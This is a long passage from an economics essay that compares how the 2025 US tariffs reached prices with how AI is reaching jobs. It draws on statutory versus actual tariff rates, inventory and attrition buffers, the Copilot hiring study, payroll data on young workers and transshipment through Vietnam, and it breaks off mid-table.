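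S&P Global, a financial data company, was less pessimistic. In its April baseline, summarized by the University of Arizona (2025), S&P expected growth to slow without a recession. It assigned a 50 percent probability to that baseline and 35 percent to a worse scenario. The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre that estimates the effects of economic policies, calculated that the 2025 tariffs would raise prices by 2.3 percent in the short run. That would cost the average household $3,800 a year, according to PYMNTS's *From Cars to Clothes, Tariffs Cost Lower-Income Consumers $1,700 Annually*.

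| Forecast | Predicted | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan: growth, last quarter to last quarter | –0.3% | About 2.0% |
| JPMorgan: unemployment, "over time" | 5.3% | 4.6% in November 2025 |
| JPMorgan: core PCE inflation by year-end | 4.4% | 2.8% for the year |
| S&P Global: growth, 2025 over 2024 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| S&P Global: consumer price inflation | 3.6% | 2.7% in the year to November |
| Yale Budget Lab: rise in prices due to tariffs | 2.3% | About 0.7% |

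The yearly growth and core inflation figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Growth on JPMorgan's measure was about 2.0 percent, compounded from the annualized quarterly rates in Fox Business' *US economy grew at 0.5% in fourth quarter* (–0.6, 3.8, 4.4 and 0.5 percent). The federal shutdown that autumn took about a point off the last quarter's annualized rate, so without it JPMorgan would have missed by slightly more. Frankel supplies the last figure in the table, from a study of prices at large retailers.

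The tariffs' size does not explain all of these misses. The AI investment boom lifted growth, and Frankel suspects that gaps in the price data during the shutdown made inflation look lower than it was. A rival explanation for the low inflation is weak demand. Economists at the San Francisco Fed, whose work Axios described, found that before the Second World War large tariff increases went with lower inflation and higher unemployment, possibly because people felt poorer and less certain. The half-point rise in unemployment in 2025 fits this explanation, but consumer spending was one of the main sources of growth that year, which counts against it.

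The Budget Lab's revisions give better evidence that the size of the shock mattered. In mid-April it estimated that tariffs would cost a household around $3,400 a year. In May, after the truce with China and a trade deal with Britain, it lowered the estimate to $2,200, as Scripps News reported. The April figure was the estimated cost if those tariffs stayed in place, and some of them were gone within a month.

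### What importers paid

Gopinath and Neiman calculate both the statutory and actual tariff rates from customs records. The records contain several entries for each product, exporting country and month, because shipments land in different districts and importers claim different tariff provisions. Gopinath and Neiman divide duty by value for each entry and treat the highest result as the statutory rate. The actual rate is the total duty on that product from that country, divided by its total value. They then average both rates, weighting each product and country by its share of 2024 imports.

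Suppose $100,000 worth of Mexican lamps arrives in one month. Importers pay a 25 percent duty on $20,000 worth and show that the rest qualify for duty-free entry. The statutory rate is the highest rate, 25 percent. The actual rate is 5 percent, because the duty collected is $5,000 on $100,000 of lamps.

Using the highest rate charged on any shipment of a product spares researchers from interpreting every proclamation, but it can mislead. If every shipment is exempt, the highest rate is zero and the measure leaves out the announced tariff. A single shipment taxed at an unusually high rate can also set the rate for the whole product.

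On this measure, the statutory tariff rate peaked at 32.8 percent in April 2025. In September it was 27.4 percent, but importers paid only 14.1 percent. Gopinath and Neiman give four reasons for the gap.

The first is shipping time. Importers pay the rate in force when a shipment begins its journey. British parts for balancing machines came by air, and the actual rate matched the 10 percent statutory rate immediately. British pumps came by ship, and the actual rate was less than half the statutory rate in April but matched it by May. For the same kind of pump shipped from Japan to the US east coast through the Panama Canal, the actual rate did not reach the statutory rate until June. A new gap opened in August, when the statutory rate on the Japanese pumps rose to 15 percent.

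The government also exempted some products and some companies that promised to build American factories. The statutory tariff on semiconductors was 24 percent, but the actual rate was 9 percent. For imports from Taiwan, which sells many semiconductors, the rates were 28 and 8 percent.

Under the USMCA, a good can usually enter free of the tariffs if enough of its value comes from the United States, Mexico and Canada, but the importer has to document this. Suppose the paperwork costs $3 on a $100 lamp. Paying an ordinary duty of 2 percent is cheaper than doing the paperwork, but with a 25 percent tariff the paperwork saves $22. The share of imports from Canada and Mexico that used the agreement rose from below 50 percent in 2024 to nearly 90 percent by September 2025, which widened the overall gap by about 2 points.

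Evasion and uneven enforcement are the fourth reason, and Gopinath and Neiman put no number on them.

Of these causes, only the shipping delay goes away by itself. Importers who have set up their USMCA paperwork have good reason to keep using it, evasion tends to get more skilful, and the government kept adding exemptions, such as those for coffee and bananas. Gopinath and Neiman therefore doubted that the actual rate would rise to the statutory rate. Two more months of data support their view. In November 2025 the statutory rate was still about 27 percent and the actual rate about 13 percent, according to NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026). The last big increases had taken effect in August, so the gap should have been closing by then if shipping delays were the main cause.

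Importers' choices of what to buy, and from where, also lowered the average tariff rate in May 2025. In *U.S. Import Tariffs in 2025*, Azzimonti and Titcomb (2026) compared a statutory rate of 17.5 percent for that month with an actual rate of 8.7 percent. Replacing the 2024 product mix with the products imported that May lowered the statutory rate by 0.6 percentage points, and then updating the source countries lowered it by another 2.7. Gopinath and Neiman's measure of the gap leaves out both effects because it holds import shares at their 2024 values.

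Azzimonti and Titcomb attribute a further 4.4 points to shipping lags, exemptions and slow collection, and leave about one point unexplained. The 4.4 is the weakest of these numbers because they derived it from the gap it is meant to explain. They selected goods that had entered duty-free in 2024 and on which actual duties fell short of the prediction, then assumed importers paid no duty on them.

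This gap between announced and effective rates was unusually large compared with the one after the 2018–19 tariffs. Those tariffs roughly doubled the average statutory rate, from 2 to 4 percent, and the gap grew from 0.5 to 1.7 points over the two years before settling at about 1 point by 2021. They fell mainly on China and a few industries, with fewer important product exemptions and no sudden reversals, and they gave importers no new reason to use the North American agreement. A forecaster in 2018 who ignored the gap would still have been wrong, though by less, because one point is a quarter of the announced 4 percent rate.

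### Why statutory rates differ

Published figures for the 2025 statutory rate are far apart. Amiti and colleagues put its peak at about 16 percent, in the same month for which Gopinath and Neiman report 27.4. Much of the difference comes from the North American agreement. Amiti and colleagues build their rate from the legal texts and count goods that qualify under the agreement as exempt by law. Canada and Mexico supplied about 28 percent of US imports in 2022, the year they use for weights, so a 25 percent tariff on all of that trade would add 7 points to the average. Gopinath and Neiman leave the exemption out of their statutory rate, so its effect becomes part of their gap. (Amiti and colleagues exclude the five weeks of extreme tariffs on China too, but that affects April and May, not September.)

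| | Month | Statutory rate | Actual rate | Share of the statutory rate that importers paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopinath and Neiman | September 2025 | 27.4% | 14.1% | 51% |
| Azzimonti and Titcomb | December 2025 | 17% | 9.3% | 55% |
| Amiti and colleagues | February 2026 | 13% | 8.5% | 65% |

The actual rates also differ, partly because they cover different months. Gopinath and Neiman hold import shares at 2024 levels. The other two use each month's trade, so their averages fall when buyers move away from heavily taxed countries.

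Each of these statutory rates is valid. Calculating how much tariff the agreement spared importers requires Gopinath and Neiman's version. But a forecaster who starts from that version and doesn't account for the agreement will overstate the shock by more than one who starts from Amiti's.

### A right effect applied to the wrong shock

Suppose each percentage point of tariff that importers actually pay raises consumer prices by 0.05 percent (an invented figure). Over 2025, the statutory rate in Gopinath and Neiman's series rose from about 4 to 27 percent, or 23 points. A forecaster who applied the 0.05 figure to that increase would predict a 1.15 percent rise in prices. But the rate actually paid rose only from about 2 to 14 percent, or 12 points, so prices would rise by 0.6 percent.

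Dividing the 0.6 percent rise by the announced 23 points understates the effect of tariffs. It gives 0.026 percent per point, about half the true effect. A forecaster who applied that figure to a later 10-point tariff with no exemptions would predict a rise of 0.26 percent, when the real one would be 0.5 percent. Azzimonti and Titcomb think a milder version of this error partly explains why they find that 98 percent of the tariffs passed through to import prices, while earlier work by Amiti and colleagues, using statutory rates, found about 90 percent.

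### What AI could do and what people use it for

An AI exposure score is like an announced tariff. In March 2026, economists at Anthropic compared such scores with records of how people use the company's Claude models. Language models could at least double the speed of 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but recorded use of Claude covered 33 percent.

The first number comes from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. For the second, a task counted as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that people had fully automated got full weight, and tasks where Claude only helped a person got half. Each occupation's score is an average across its tasks, with more weight on those that take more of the working day. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent, and data entry workers reached 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers were in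 occupations with no coverage, such as cooks and bartenders.

The gap between 94 and 33 percent is less exact than it looks. Assistive use gets half weight, so if people used Claude as an assistant on 66 percent of their tasks and automated none, their coverage would be 33 percent. The gap therefore partly reflects how people use AI on the tasks where they do use it. The 33 percent would be higher if it included work done with other companies' models. The 94 percent rests on ratings of what language models could do in early 2023, and it would also be higher if it accounted for how greatly models have improved since then.

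The ratings pick out the right kind of work. Of the tasks in Anthropic's usage data, 97 percent fell in categories that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. But the ratings are a poor guide to how much of that work people have handed over to AI.

A forecaster who mistakes exposure to AI for adoption makes the same error as one who mistakes an announced tariff for the effective rate. Anthropic's economists found that for every 10 points of coverage, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects an occupation's employment growth to 2034 to be 0.6 points lower. This is a weak link between a usage measure and another forecast, and it does not show that AI causes the difference, but it can illustrate the size of the error. An occupation with 33 percent coverage has projected growth about 2 points lower than one with none. Putting exposure of 94 percent into the same formula gives 5.6 points,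 nearly three times as much, although the effect per point is the same. Anthropic's economists found no link between the projections and the Eloundou scores alone.

The same thing happened with offshoring, an earlier technology-driven shock. A well-known attempt to measure which jobs firms could move abroad classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but Anthropic's economists point out that most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

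### What keeps tasks out

People still do some exposed tasks because models do them badly, and others because of laws, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed. Anthropic's economists agreed with the rating but had not seen anyone use Claude for the task.

US law explains part of this. For controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers and many sedatives, a federal regulation (21 CFR 1306.04) requires that "an individual practitioner" issue the prescription for a legitimate medical purpose. In practice that means a doctor or another person licensed to prescribe, not an AI model. The rule also makes the prescriber responsible for prescribing properly, so a clinic cannot shift the blame to its software.

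An importer pays no tariff on an exempt lamp, but a rule that a doctor must approve every prescription refill shields only part of the task from AI. A model can still read the patient's chart, check for dangerous drug combinations and draft the refill. If a refill takes a doctor five minutes and approving the draft takes one, the rule protects one minute in five. Exposure scores that count the whole task as open to AI therefore overstate the effect, while forecasters who treat the whole task as closed understate it.

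Under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health records law, a clinic may send patient records to an outside company working on its behalf only if that company has agreed in writing to limit its use of the records and protect them. This keeps a nurse from pasting a chart into a consumer chatbot, but the clinic can remove the barrier by buying a version of the same model from a company that signs the agreement. Clients can also forbid their suppliers to use AI on their work, and some law firms' clients do.

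Liability keeps some tasks with people even where no rule forbids AI. The accounting firm saves $18 on each batch of invoices by using AI, since a person costs $40 and AI with checking costs $22. Suppose a tax filing has the same costs, but using AI adds a 1 in 200 chance of a mistake that costs the firm $5,000. The expected loss is $25 per filing, which exceeds the $18 saving, so the firm keeps a person on the work. If a better model cuts the chance to 1 in 500, the expected loss falls to $10 and the firm switches all its filings to AI at once, even though no law has changed and the model has improved only a little.

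### Where the comparison breaks down

Firms want to avoid tariffs but usually want the savings that AI offers. Higher tariffs make importers work harder to qualify for exemptions, which is why use of the North American agreement nearly doubled, and this widens the gap between the announced and the effective shock. More capable AI narrows the gap, because it gives employers more reason to get past whatever keeps a task with people, by buying compliant software, renegotiating a client contract or lobbying to change the rules. Those with a reason to defend the exemption are mostly licensed workers, who may be well organized but do not decide what software the firm buys.

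The lag in AI adoption is also harder to predict than the lag in tariffs. In April 2025, shipping schedules showed roughly when the last pre-tariff pumps would land, but there is no comparable schedule for when hospitals and accounting firms will adopt AI.

Governments can grant or withdraw exemptions from both tariff and AI shocks. Trump exempted qualifying Canadian and Mexican goods two days after taxing them. A state legislature could let software renew routine prescriptions, or forbid it. Forecasters can't infer these decisions from a tariff schedule or an AI exposure score. A court could also strike down the tariffs themselves and order refunds, but nothing comparable can remove a model's abilities. The announced figure for AI exposure mostly rises as researchers re-rate tasks against newer models.

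How far off an announced figure is depends on the date of the forecast. For the effect of tariffs in 2025, the actual rate was the better number, and it had barely moved two months later. For the effect of AI on programmers and other computer workers in 2026, today's coverage of 33 percent is closer to the truth than 94 percent, but for 2030 it could be much too low. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics ratio, coverage of 33 percent is associated with growth 2 points lower, 60 percent with 3.6 points and 94 percent with 5.6. Using today's figure for 2030 assumes that barriers to adoption will hold for four years, which is as strong an assumption as that they will all be gone.

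## Buffers that buy time: inventories of goods, and hiring instead of layoffs

In 2025 importers paid about half the tariff the government had announced. The duties they did pay were slow to raise the cost of the goods being sold, because many sellers still had stock they had bought earlier. Employers have a similar buffer because some workers quit each month, so a firm that needs fewer staff can often wait for people to leave instead of laying them off.

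### How a stockpile delays a cost increase

Suppose the lamp importer sells 1,000 lamps a month. When the 25 percent tariff starts on April 1, 2025, it has 6,000 lamps in its warehouse, a six-month supply, all bought at $100. Every lamp it buys after that costs $125.

If the importer orders nothing until the warehouse is empty, each lamp it sells costs it $100 until the end of September and $125 from October 1. Its average cost for the calendar year is $106.25, because nine months of sales came from old stock. An economist who predicted a $25 increase would find only a quarter of it in the 2025 accounts, and the rest would appear in 2026.

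If the importer instead keeps buying 1,000 lamps a month and averages the cost of everything in the warehouse, its cost per lamp rises gradually. In April, it adds 1,000 lamps at $125 to 6,000 at $100, and the average becomes $103.57. Each later month closes one-seventh of the remaining gap to $125.

| Cost per lamp sold in | Old stock first | Average of old and new |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $100 | $103.57 |
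| June | $100 | $109.26 |
| September | $100 | $115.09 |
| December | $125 | $118.76 |
| March 2026 | $125 | $121.07 |

The average comes within a dollar of $125 only in December 2026, 21 months after the tariff began.

Neither method determines the shop price. An importer could charge $175 from the first day, reasoning that it must replace each lamp it sells with one that costs $125.

Storage and interest costs limit the size of a stockpile. If holding a lamp costs $1.50 a month, buying early to avoid a $25 duty saves money on lamps the importer will sell within about 16 months. For a $10 duty, the limit is under seven months. Larger tariffs so justify larger stockpiles, if importers have enough warning and the goods can be stored that long.

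### What importers stockpiled in 2025

American importers began buying early after the November 2024 election and continued until May 2025, according to Frankel. In the government's first published figures, imports of goods and services averaged about $340 billion a month in 2024. They were about $400 billion each month in January and February 2025 and about $420 billion in March, then dropped to about $350 billion in April. As a rough measure of the early buying, first-quarter imports were some $200 billion above the 2024 average, a little over half a month of normal imports.

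Shops' stocks of goods grew by less than that. Frankel notes that gold from Switzerland and weight-loss drugs from Ireland made up an especially large share of the early buying, and a stockpile of gold does not hold down the prices of household goods.

Frankel also cites an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that importers saved as much as $6.5 billion, or 13.1 percent of the new tariff bill through May, by buying early and by changing which countries they bought from. Buying early therefore saved less than that on its own, even in the months when it should have helped most.

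Evidence on how long the stock lasted is indirect. Retailers commonly hold their prices until the cheaper goods are gone, but the study of large retailers that Frankel relies on, by Alberto Cavallo and co-authors, found that prices of tariffed goods began rising in April 2025. Some sellers therefore either had little stock or did not wait. By the end of December, Frankel described the stocks as already depleted and attributed most of the remaining cushion to profit margins. For most goods, the stockpile probably delayed price increases by a few months.

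### Attrition and labour hoarding

A firm that hoards labour keeps surplus staff, much as it might stockpile goods, and may later lay those workers off all at once. Attrition reduces staff gradually, because the firm closes posts after people leave them, leaving nobody in those posts to lay off later.

A firm with more staff than it needs can wait for people to quit instead of laying them off. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), an average of 2 percent of US employees quit their jobs each month in 2025. At that rate, someone leaves a ten-person accounting firm about every five months. If AI takes over the work of one full-time bookkeeper who costs $40 an hour, keeping a spare person for five months costs about $35,000. With a layoff, the firm pays severance, perhaps a lawyer, and the cost of recruiting and training someone if the work comes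 back. The firm waits if it expects the layoff to cost more. A firm with 1,000 staff and ten to spare would need to wait only about two weeks, provided the people who quit are in the right jobs.

Uncertainty gives firms another reason to delay layoffs. Frankel argues that companies hurt by the 2025 tariffs held off on layoffs partly because they could not tell whether the tariffs would last. Managers may also keep workers for reasons unrelated to profit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, quotes the political writer Richard Hanania, who listed eight reasons a middle manager might keep people whose reports AI could write, including having someone to share the blame and subordinates "to boss around". Hanania gave no data to support his argument, and competition should reduce such habits in firms that have to match a rival's costs.

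### One worker in eleven, over ten years

Goldman's figure of one worker in eleven displaced, or about 15 million people over a decade, averages 1.5 million a year. Americans left 62.8 million jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Of those, 38 million were quits, 21.2 million were layoffs and dismissals, and the other 3.5 million were due to retirement, death, disability and transfers. Goldman's yearly displacement would equal about 4 percent of the quits.

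That comparison overstates the buffer, because people quit most often in jobs that AI barely affects. In January 2026, 6.1 percent of workers in hotels and restaurants left their jobs, against 1.9 percent in finance and insurance. It is fairer to use Korinek and colleagues' quit rate for cognitive workers, which is more than 7 percent a year. If all 15 million displaced workers came from cognitive occupations, those occupations would shrink by about 1.5 percent a year. Employers could achieve that by leaving one vacancy in five unfilled. If the same displacement took three years, they would have to leave about two in three unfilled.

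Quits are also less dependable than that arithmetic implies. People quit when they expect to find something better, so a hiring slowdown reduces the number who leave. Americans quit 1.3 million fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2024. If quits among cognitive workers halved while firms were trying to cut jobs within three years, attrition would no longer be enough.

When employers reduce staff through attrition, the harm falls on applicants. If 70 of an occupation's 1,000 workers leave each year, employers hire 70 to keep employment steady. If they want 15 fewer workers by the end of the year, they hire 55, so employment falls by 1.5 percent and hiring by 21 percent. Experienced applicants often have a job to stay in while they look, but people leaving college do not.

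The change would not stand out in national figures either. Employers hired 63 million people in 2025, 1.5 million fewer than the year before. That drop happens to match a full year of the displacement Goldman estimates, but the total doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, was related to AI.

### Evidence from firms that bought a coding assistant

The most direct evidence that employers adjust to AI through hiring comes from Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a November study of 5,414 multinational firms. It examines GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions inside a programmer's editor. (Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

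Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that did not gives contradictory results. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, technical hiring at the eventual buyers fell 10.1 percent relative to the others, but their technical workforce was 6.7 percent larger. The buyers had hired heavily in 2021 and then slowed down, which would produce both results even if AI had no effect. The same problem casts doubt on findings that employment grew faster at firms that adopted AI.

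Raymond and Dillon therefore compared firms whose GitHub contracts had come up for review with firms still waiting for their review. All the firms already paid for GitHub's service for storing and reviewing code, and their contract review dates were set before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. A large company needs its legal, security and purchasing staff to approve new software, and a scheduled contract review brings them together anyway. Reaching the review date therefore made firms more likely to adopt Copilot for reasons unconnected with their hiring plans.

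A year after the review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot and were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. The hiring figure is an average that includes many firms whose decision the review did not change. Scaling it to the firms that bought Copilot because of the review gives a 29 percent fall in quarterly hiring. This assumes that a review affects hiring only through Copilot, which two checks support. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and the same firms did not hire fewer accountants after later reviews.

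The 29 percent figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. The 7.6 percent figure is more certain, though it is only narrowly statistically significant.

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in separations, which include quits and layoffs, and ruled out an increase of more than about 12 percent. Total technical headcount did not detectably change either. The average firm employed 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6 percent cut in hiring means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2 percent of the technical staff.

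Firms that the review prompted to buy Copilot hired roughly 40 percent fewer junior software engineers, while their hiring of experienced ones held steady. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the roles that involve the most coding, and buying it lowered that share to an estimated 52 percent. Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers, and the ones they hired had 1.3 more years of experience and more often held an advanced degree.

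The data end in June 2025, before large companies could get their own versions of Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can carry out longer programming tasks. Managers may also have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, before it had saved any time. If they were too optimistic, hiring could recover. Some graduates whom large companies turned down may have found work at smaller ones, which the study would not detect.

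Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the post-2022 drop in technical hiring to wider causes, such as rising interest rates, rather than to Copilot. The drop began in March 2022, as the Federal Reserve started raising rates. Among firms that never bought Copilot, monthly technical hiring fell from 2.7 percent of staff to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

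Payroll records cover more recent months and more kinds of work. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026, updated in August), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall, and employment across all ages rose by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group.

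The shortfall came from reduced hiring. After 2022, young workers' separation rates fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Displacing existing workers would have pushed those rates up. Raymond and Dillon found the same pattern with a different method, which makes it more credible.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and their tests of other explanations gave mixed results. The table shows the employment gap between 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed occupations, after allowing for other differences between the occupations.

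| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap in this test, but controlling for education halves it. With all three included, the remaining gap is estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero. Graduate jobs may have suffered for some reason other than AI, such as a correction after the pandemic hiring boom. Or AI may be best at the written, teachable knowledge that colleges provide, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

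The evidence on timing is also mixed. Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research point out that models were very limited in 2022 and that two studies date the start of the hiring decline to before ChatGPT. They find an AI effect more plausible from 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which would not be expected if interest rates were the cause.

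Government data show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The drop in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had adopted the technology, which raises doubt about whether AI caused it.

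New graduates' earnings can fall even if employers don't cut the salary for any job, because some graduates end up in lower-paid jobs instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, but another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that new graduates from the most AI-exposed majors had initial earnings 13 percent lower and employment rates 5 percentage points lower. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

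### A million and a half missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US estimated the total shortfall in white-collar jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, count about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, against 33.4 million if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. They say that employers never hired for the missing 1.5 million jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

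The size of the gap depends on the trend line. Interest rates were unusually low for much of 2005 to 2019, which favoured software, finance and other white-collar industries. If borrowing costs stay higher, the old trend was too steep and part of the 1.5 million would not have appeared anyway. The researchers name higher rates and the unwinding of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes of the gap.

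Over-hiring is a weaker alternative explanation than it sounds. If firms hired people in 2021 whom they would otherwise have hired in 2024, employment would rise above its trend and then return to it. That would account for a fall since 2023, but not for employment 4.5 percent below the trend, unless firms had overcorrected or the trend was wrong.

The researchers' figures on job adverts link the shortfall more closely to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged across the wider economy. These changes are small, and the 2021–26 average includes the boom.

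Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that in October 2026 openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. AI should be slowing recruitment in both fields. But an opening is only an intention to hire, and the monthly numbers are volatile. In January 2026, openings in finance and insurance rose from 129,000 to 313,000, while hires fell from 136,000 to 113,000. Across the economy, the hiring rate in October stayed at 3.4 percent and the layoff rate at 1 percent.

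### Whether the buffer empties in a recession

Goldman's economists think the calm will end. In October 2026, as Lichtenberg reports, Briggs wrote that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. In the 25 occupations that technology hit hardest, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

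Suppose AI makes 30 posts a year unnecessary at a firm of 1,000 people. Each year the firm closes 20 posts as people leave and keeps the other ten workers, who have not quit. After four years it has 920 staff and work for 880. Then a recession cuts its work by 5 percent, to enough for 836. The firm now has 84 people too many, 40 of them because of the earlier automation. It was reluctant to dismiss ten people in a good year, but now it is already paying lawyers and damaging morale, and dismissing another 40 people adds little to the legal bills or the harm to morale.

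Attrition alone would not produce such a burst, since the firm would have reached 880 before the recession. Goldman's argument therefore holds only if firms are hoarding labour now or putting off automation until they are short of money. In its November outlook for 2027, Goldman expects the current pattern of few hires and few layoffs to last one more year before AI displacement has a larger effect, but it does not forecast a recession.

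The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that essentially all the employment loss in routine occupations happened during downturns. They also found that jobs returned slowly after recent US recessions, even as output recovered, because the lost routine jobs never came back.

Critics have questioned both the mechanism and how widely it applies. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan, in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*, showed that middle-skill jobs have always been more sensitive to recessions than other jobs, partly because volatile industries employ so many middle-skill workers. A factory that loses orders lays off machine operators whether or not it has bought a robot. This explains why middle-skill jobs disappear in recessions better than it explains why they don't come back afterwards.

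Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested the second part in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, using data on 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, industries that relied more on routine work or were more exposed to robots did not regain jobs more slowly in recent decades. If technology were enough to cause jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too. Jobless recoveries in the United States may depend on how easily employers there can dismiss people, in which case Goldman's warning could still hold for that country.

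The routine-job pattern also may not carry over to AI. In recessions, factory workers and clerks have usually lost more jobs than managers and professionals, but many of the jobs now exposed to AI are managerial or professional. Firms might hold on to professionals in a recession, as they have before, or they might lay them off as they once did clerks, if AI has made them as easy to replace.

### Telling a delayed effect from an absent one

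In early November 2026, the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record, according to Lichtenberg. Claims this low are consistent with AI displacing few people, but also with firms shrinking by attrition or postponing layoffs. Another year of low layoffs would not contradict Goldman's forecast either, because Goldman does not expect the larger effect until after 2027.

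Stockpiles can explain flat prices after the tariffs only until stocks are back to normal and new purchases carry the duty. If prices are still flat then, an economist has to look for another reason, such as shrinking margins.

For AI and hiring, the equivalent is a growing gap in headcount. Raymond and Dillon calculate that a 7.6 percent hiring cut, if it continued, would leave the average firm's technical workforce about 3.5 percent smaller after roughly two years. If these firms later return to their old size, they only postponed hiring, but if they are still smaller and produce as much software, AI has replaced work that new recruits would have done.

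Labor hoarding is harder to spot because the surplus workers are still on the payroll. Output per worker is the best clue. A firm that hoards labor should be able to cut staff without losing output, so if firms that use AI heavily have been hoarding, their output per worker should jump when they make cuts. If output falls along with staff, the workers they cut were doing necessary work.

A fall in interest rates would help test the rival explanations. If firms then resume hiring young people for exposed jobs, high rates probably caused most of the shortfall. If the shortfall keeps widening, AI becomes the better explanation. For Goldman's version to hold, employment in exposed occupations would have to fall further in the next recession than it did in comparable past ones, and stay down after output had recovered.

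## Rerouting: new suppliers, new tasks, new employers

Stockpiles and attrition mostly delay a shock's effects, but rerouting, which moves purchases, tasks or workers away from the shock, can last for years. For workers, it may mean leaving the firm. If the accounting firm has no other work for its bookkeeper, the bookkeeper has to find a new employer or occupation and bears most of the cost of moving.

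### Where the imports went

Suppose the tariff covers only lamps from China. The importer can buy from a Vietnamese factory that makes its own lamps, perhaps from Chinese parts, in which case lamp production has moved to Vietnam. Alternatively, a Chinese factory can ship finished lamps to Vietnam, where an exporter relabels them and sends them on to the United States. This is transshipment, a form of evasion, because a lamp's legal origin depends on where it was made. US customs statistics count both kinds of lamp as imports from Vietnam. The importer can also switch to an American factory, which is the only one of these choices that reduces imports.

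China supplied 22 percent of US goods imports at the end of 2017, about 12 percent at the end of 2024 and 8 percent in September 2025, according to Gopinath and Neiman. Vietnam and India gained large shares. China's share kept falling from 2021 to 2024, when tariff rates were stable, which suggests that many buyers took years to move.

Gopinath and Neiman's comparison of US spending on the same product from different countries also suggests that switching suppliers takes time. Over the two years to December 2019, each 1 percent that tariffs added to the cost of a country's goods reduced spending on them by about 2.8 percent. Over the year to September 2025, the reduction was 1.1 percent, and most of those tariffs had been in force for less than six months. The gap narrows when larger trade flows get more weight, with reductions of 3.5 percent in the earlier period and 2.4 percent in the later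 one.

American suppliers seem to have gained less. US imports fell from roughly 12 percent of GDP in 2018 to slightly above 10 percent in 2020, but were back above 11 percent just before the 2025 tariffs. The pandemic makes the 2020 figure hard to interpret. Buying from American suppliers does not avoid the tariffs entirely, because American factories use imported parts. Gopinath and Neiman calculate that the 2025 tariffs raised manufacturers' costs as much as a production tax of more than 1 percent would have.

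### How much of Vietnam's gain was Chinese

Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues measured transshipment in *Exports in Disguise?* using records of individual shipments into and out of Vietnam. They call it "rerouting" and use that word only for this kind of evasion. For each product, province and quarter, they compared the value of imports from China with the value of exports to the United States, and counted the smaller of the two as transshipped. If a province imports $60,000 of Chinese lamps in a quarter and exports $100,000 of lamps to the United States, they count $60,000 as transshipped.

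The method can overcount because some of the Chinese lamps may have gone to Vietnamese homes. It also misses lamps that cross a provincial border before export or sit in a warehouse until the next quarter.

Vietnam's yearly exports to the United States grew by $52.8 billion between 2018 and 2021. Iyoha and colleagues divide the increase as follows:

| Part of the increase | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
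| Transshipped Chinese goods | 8.8% | $4.6 billion |
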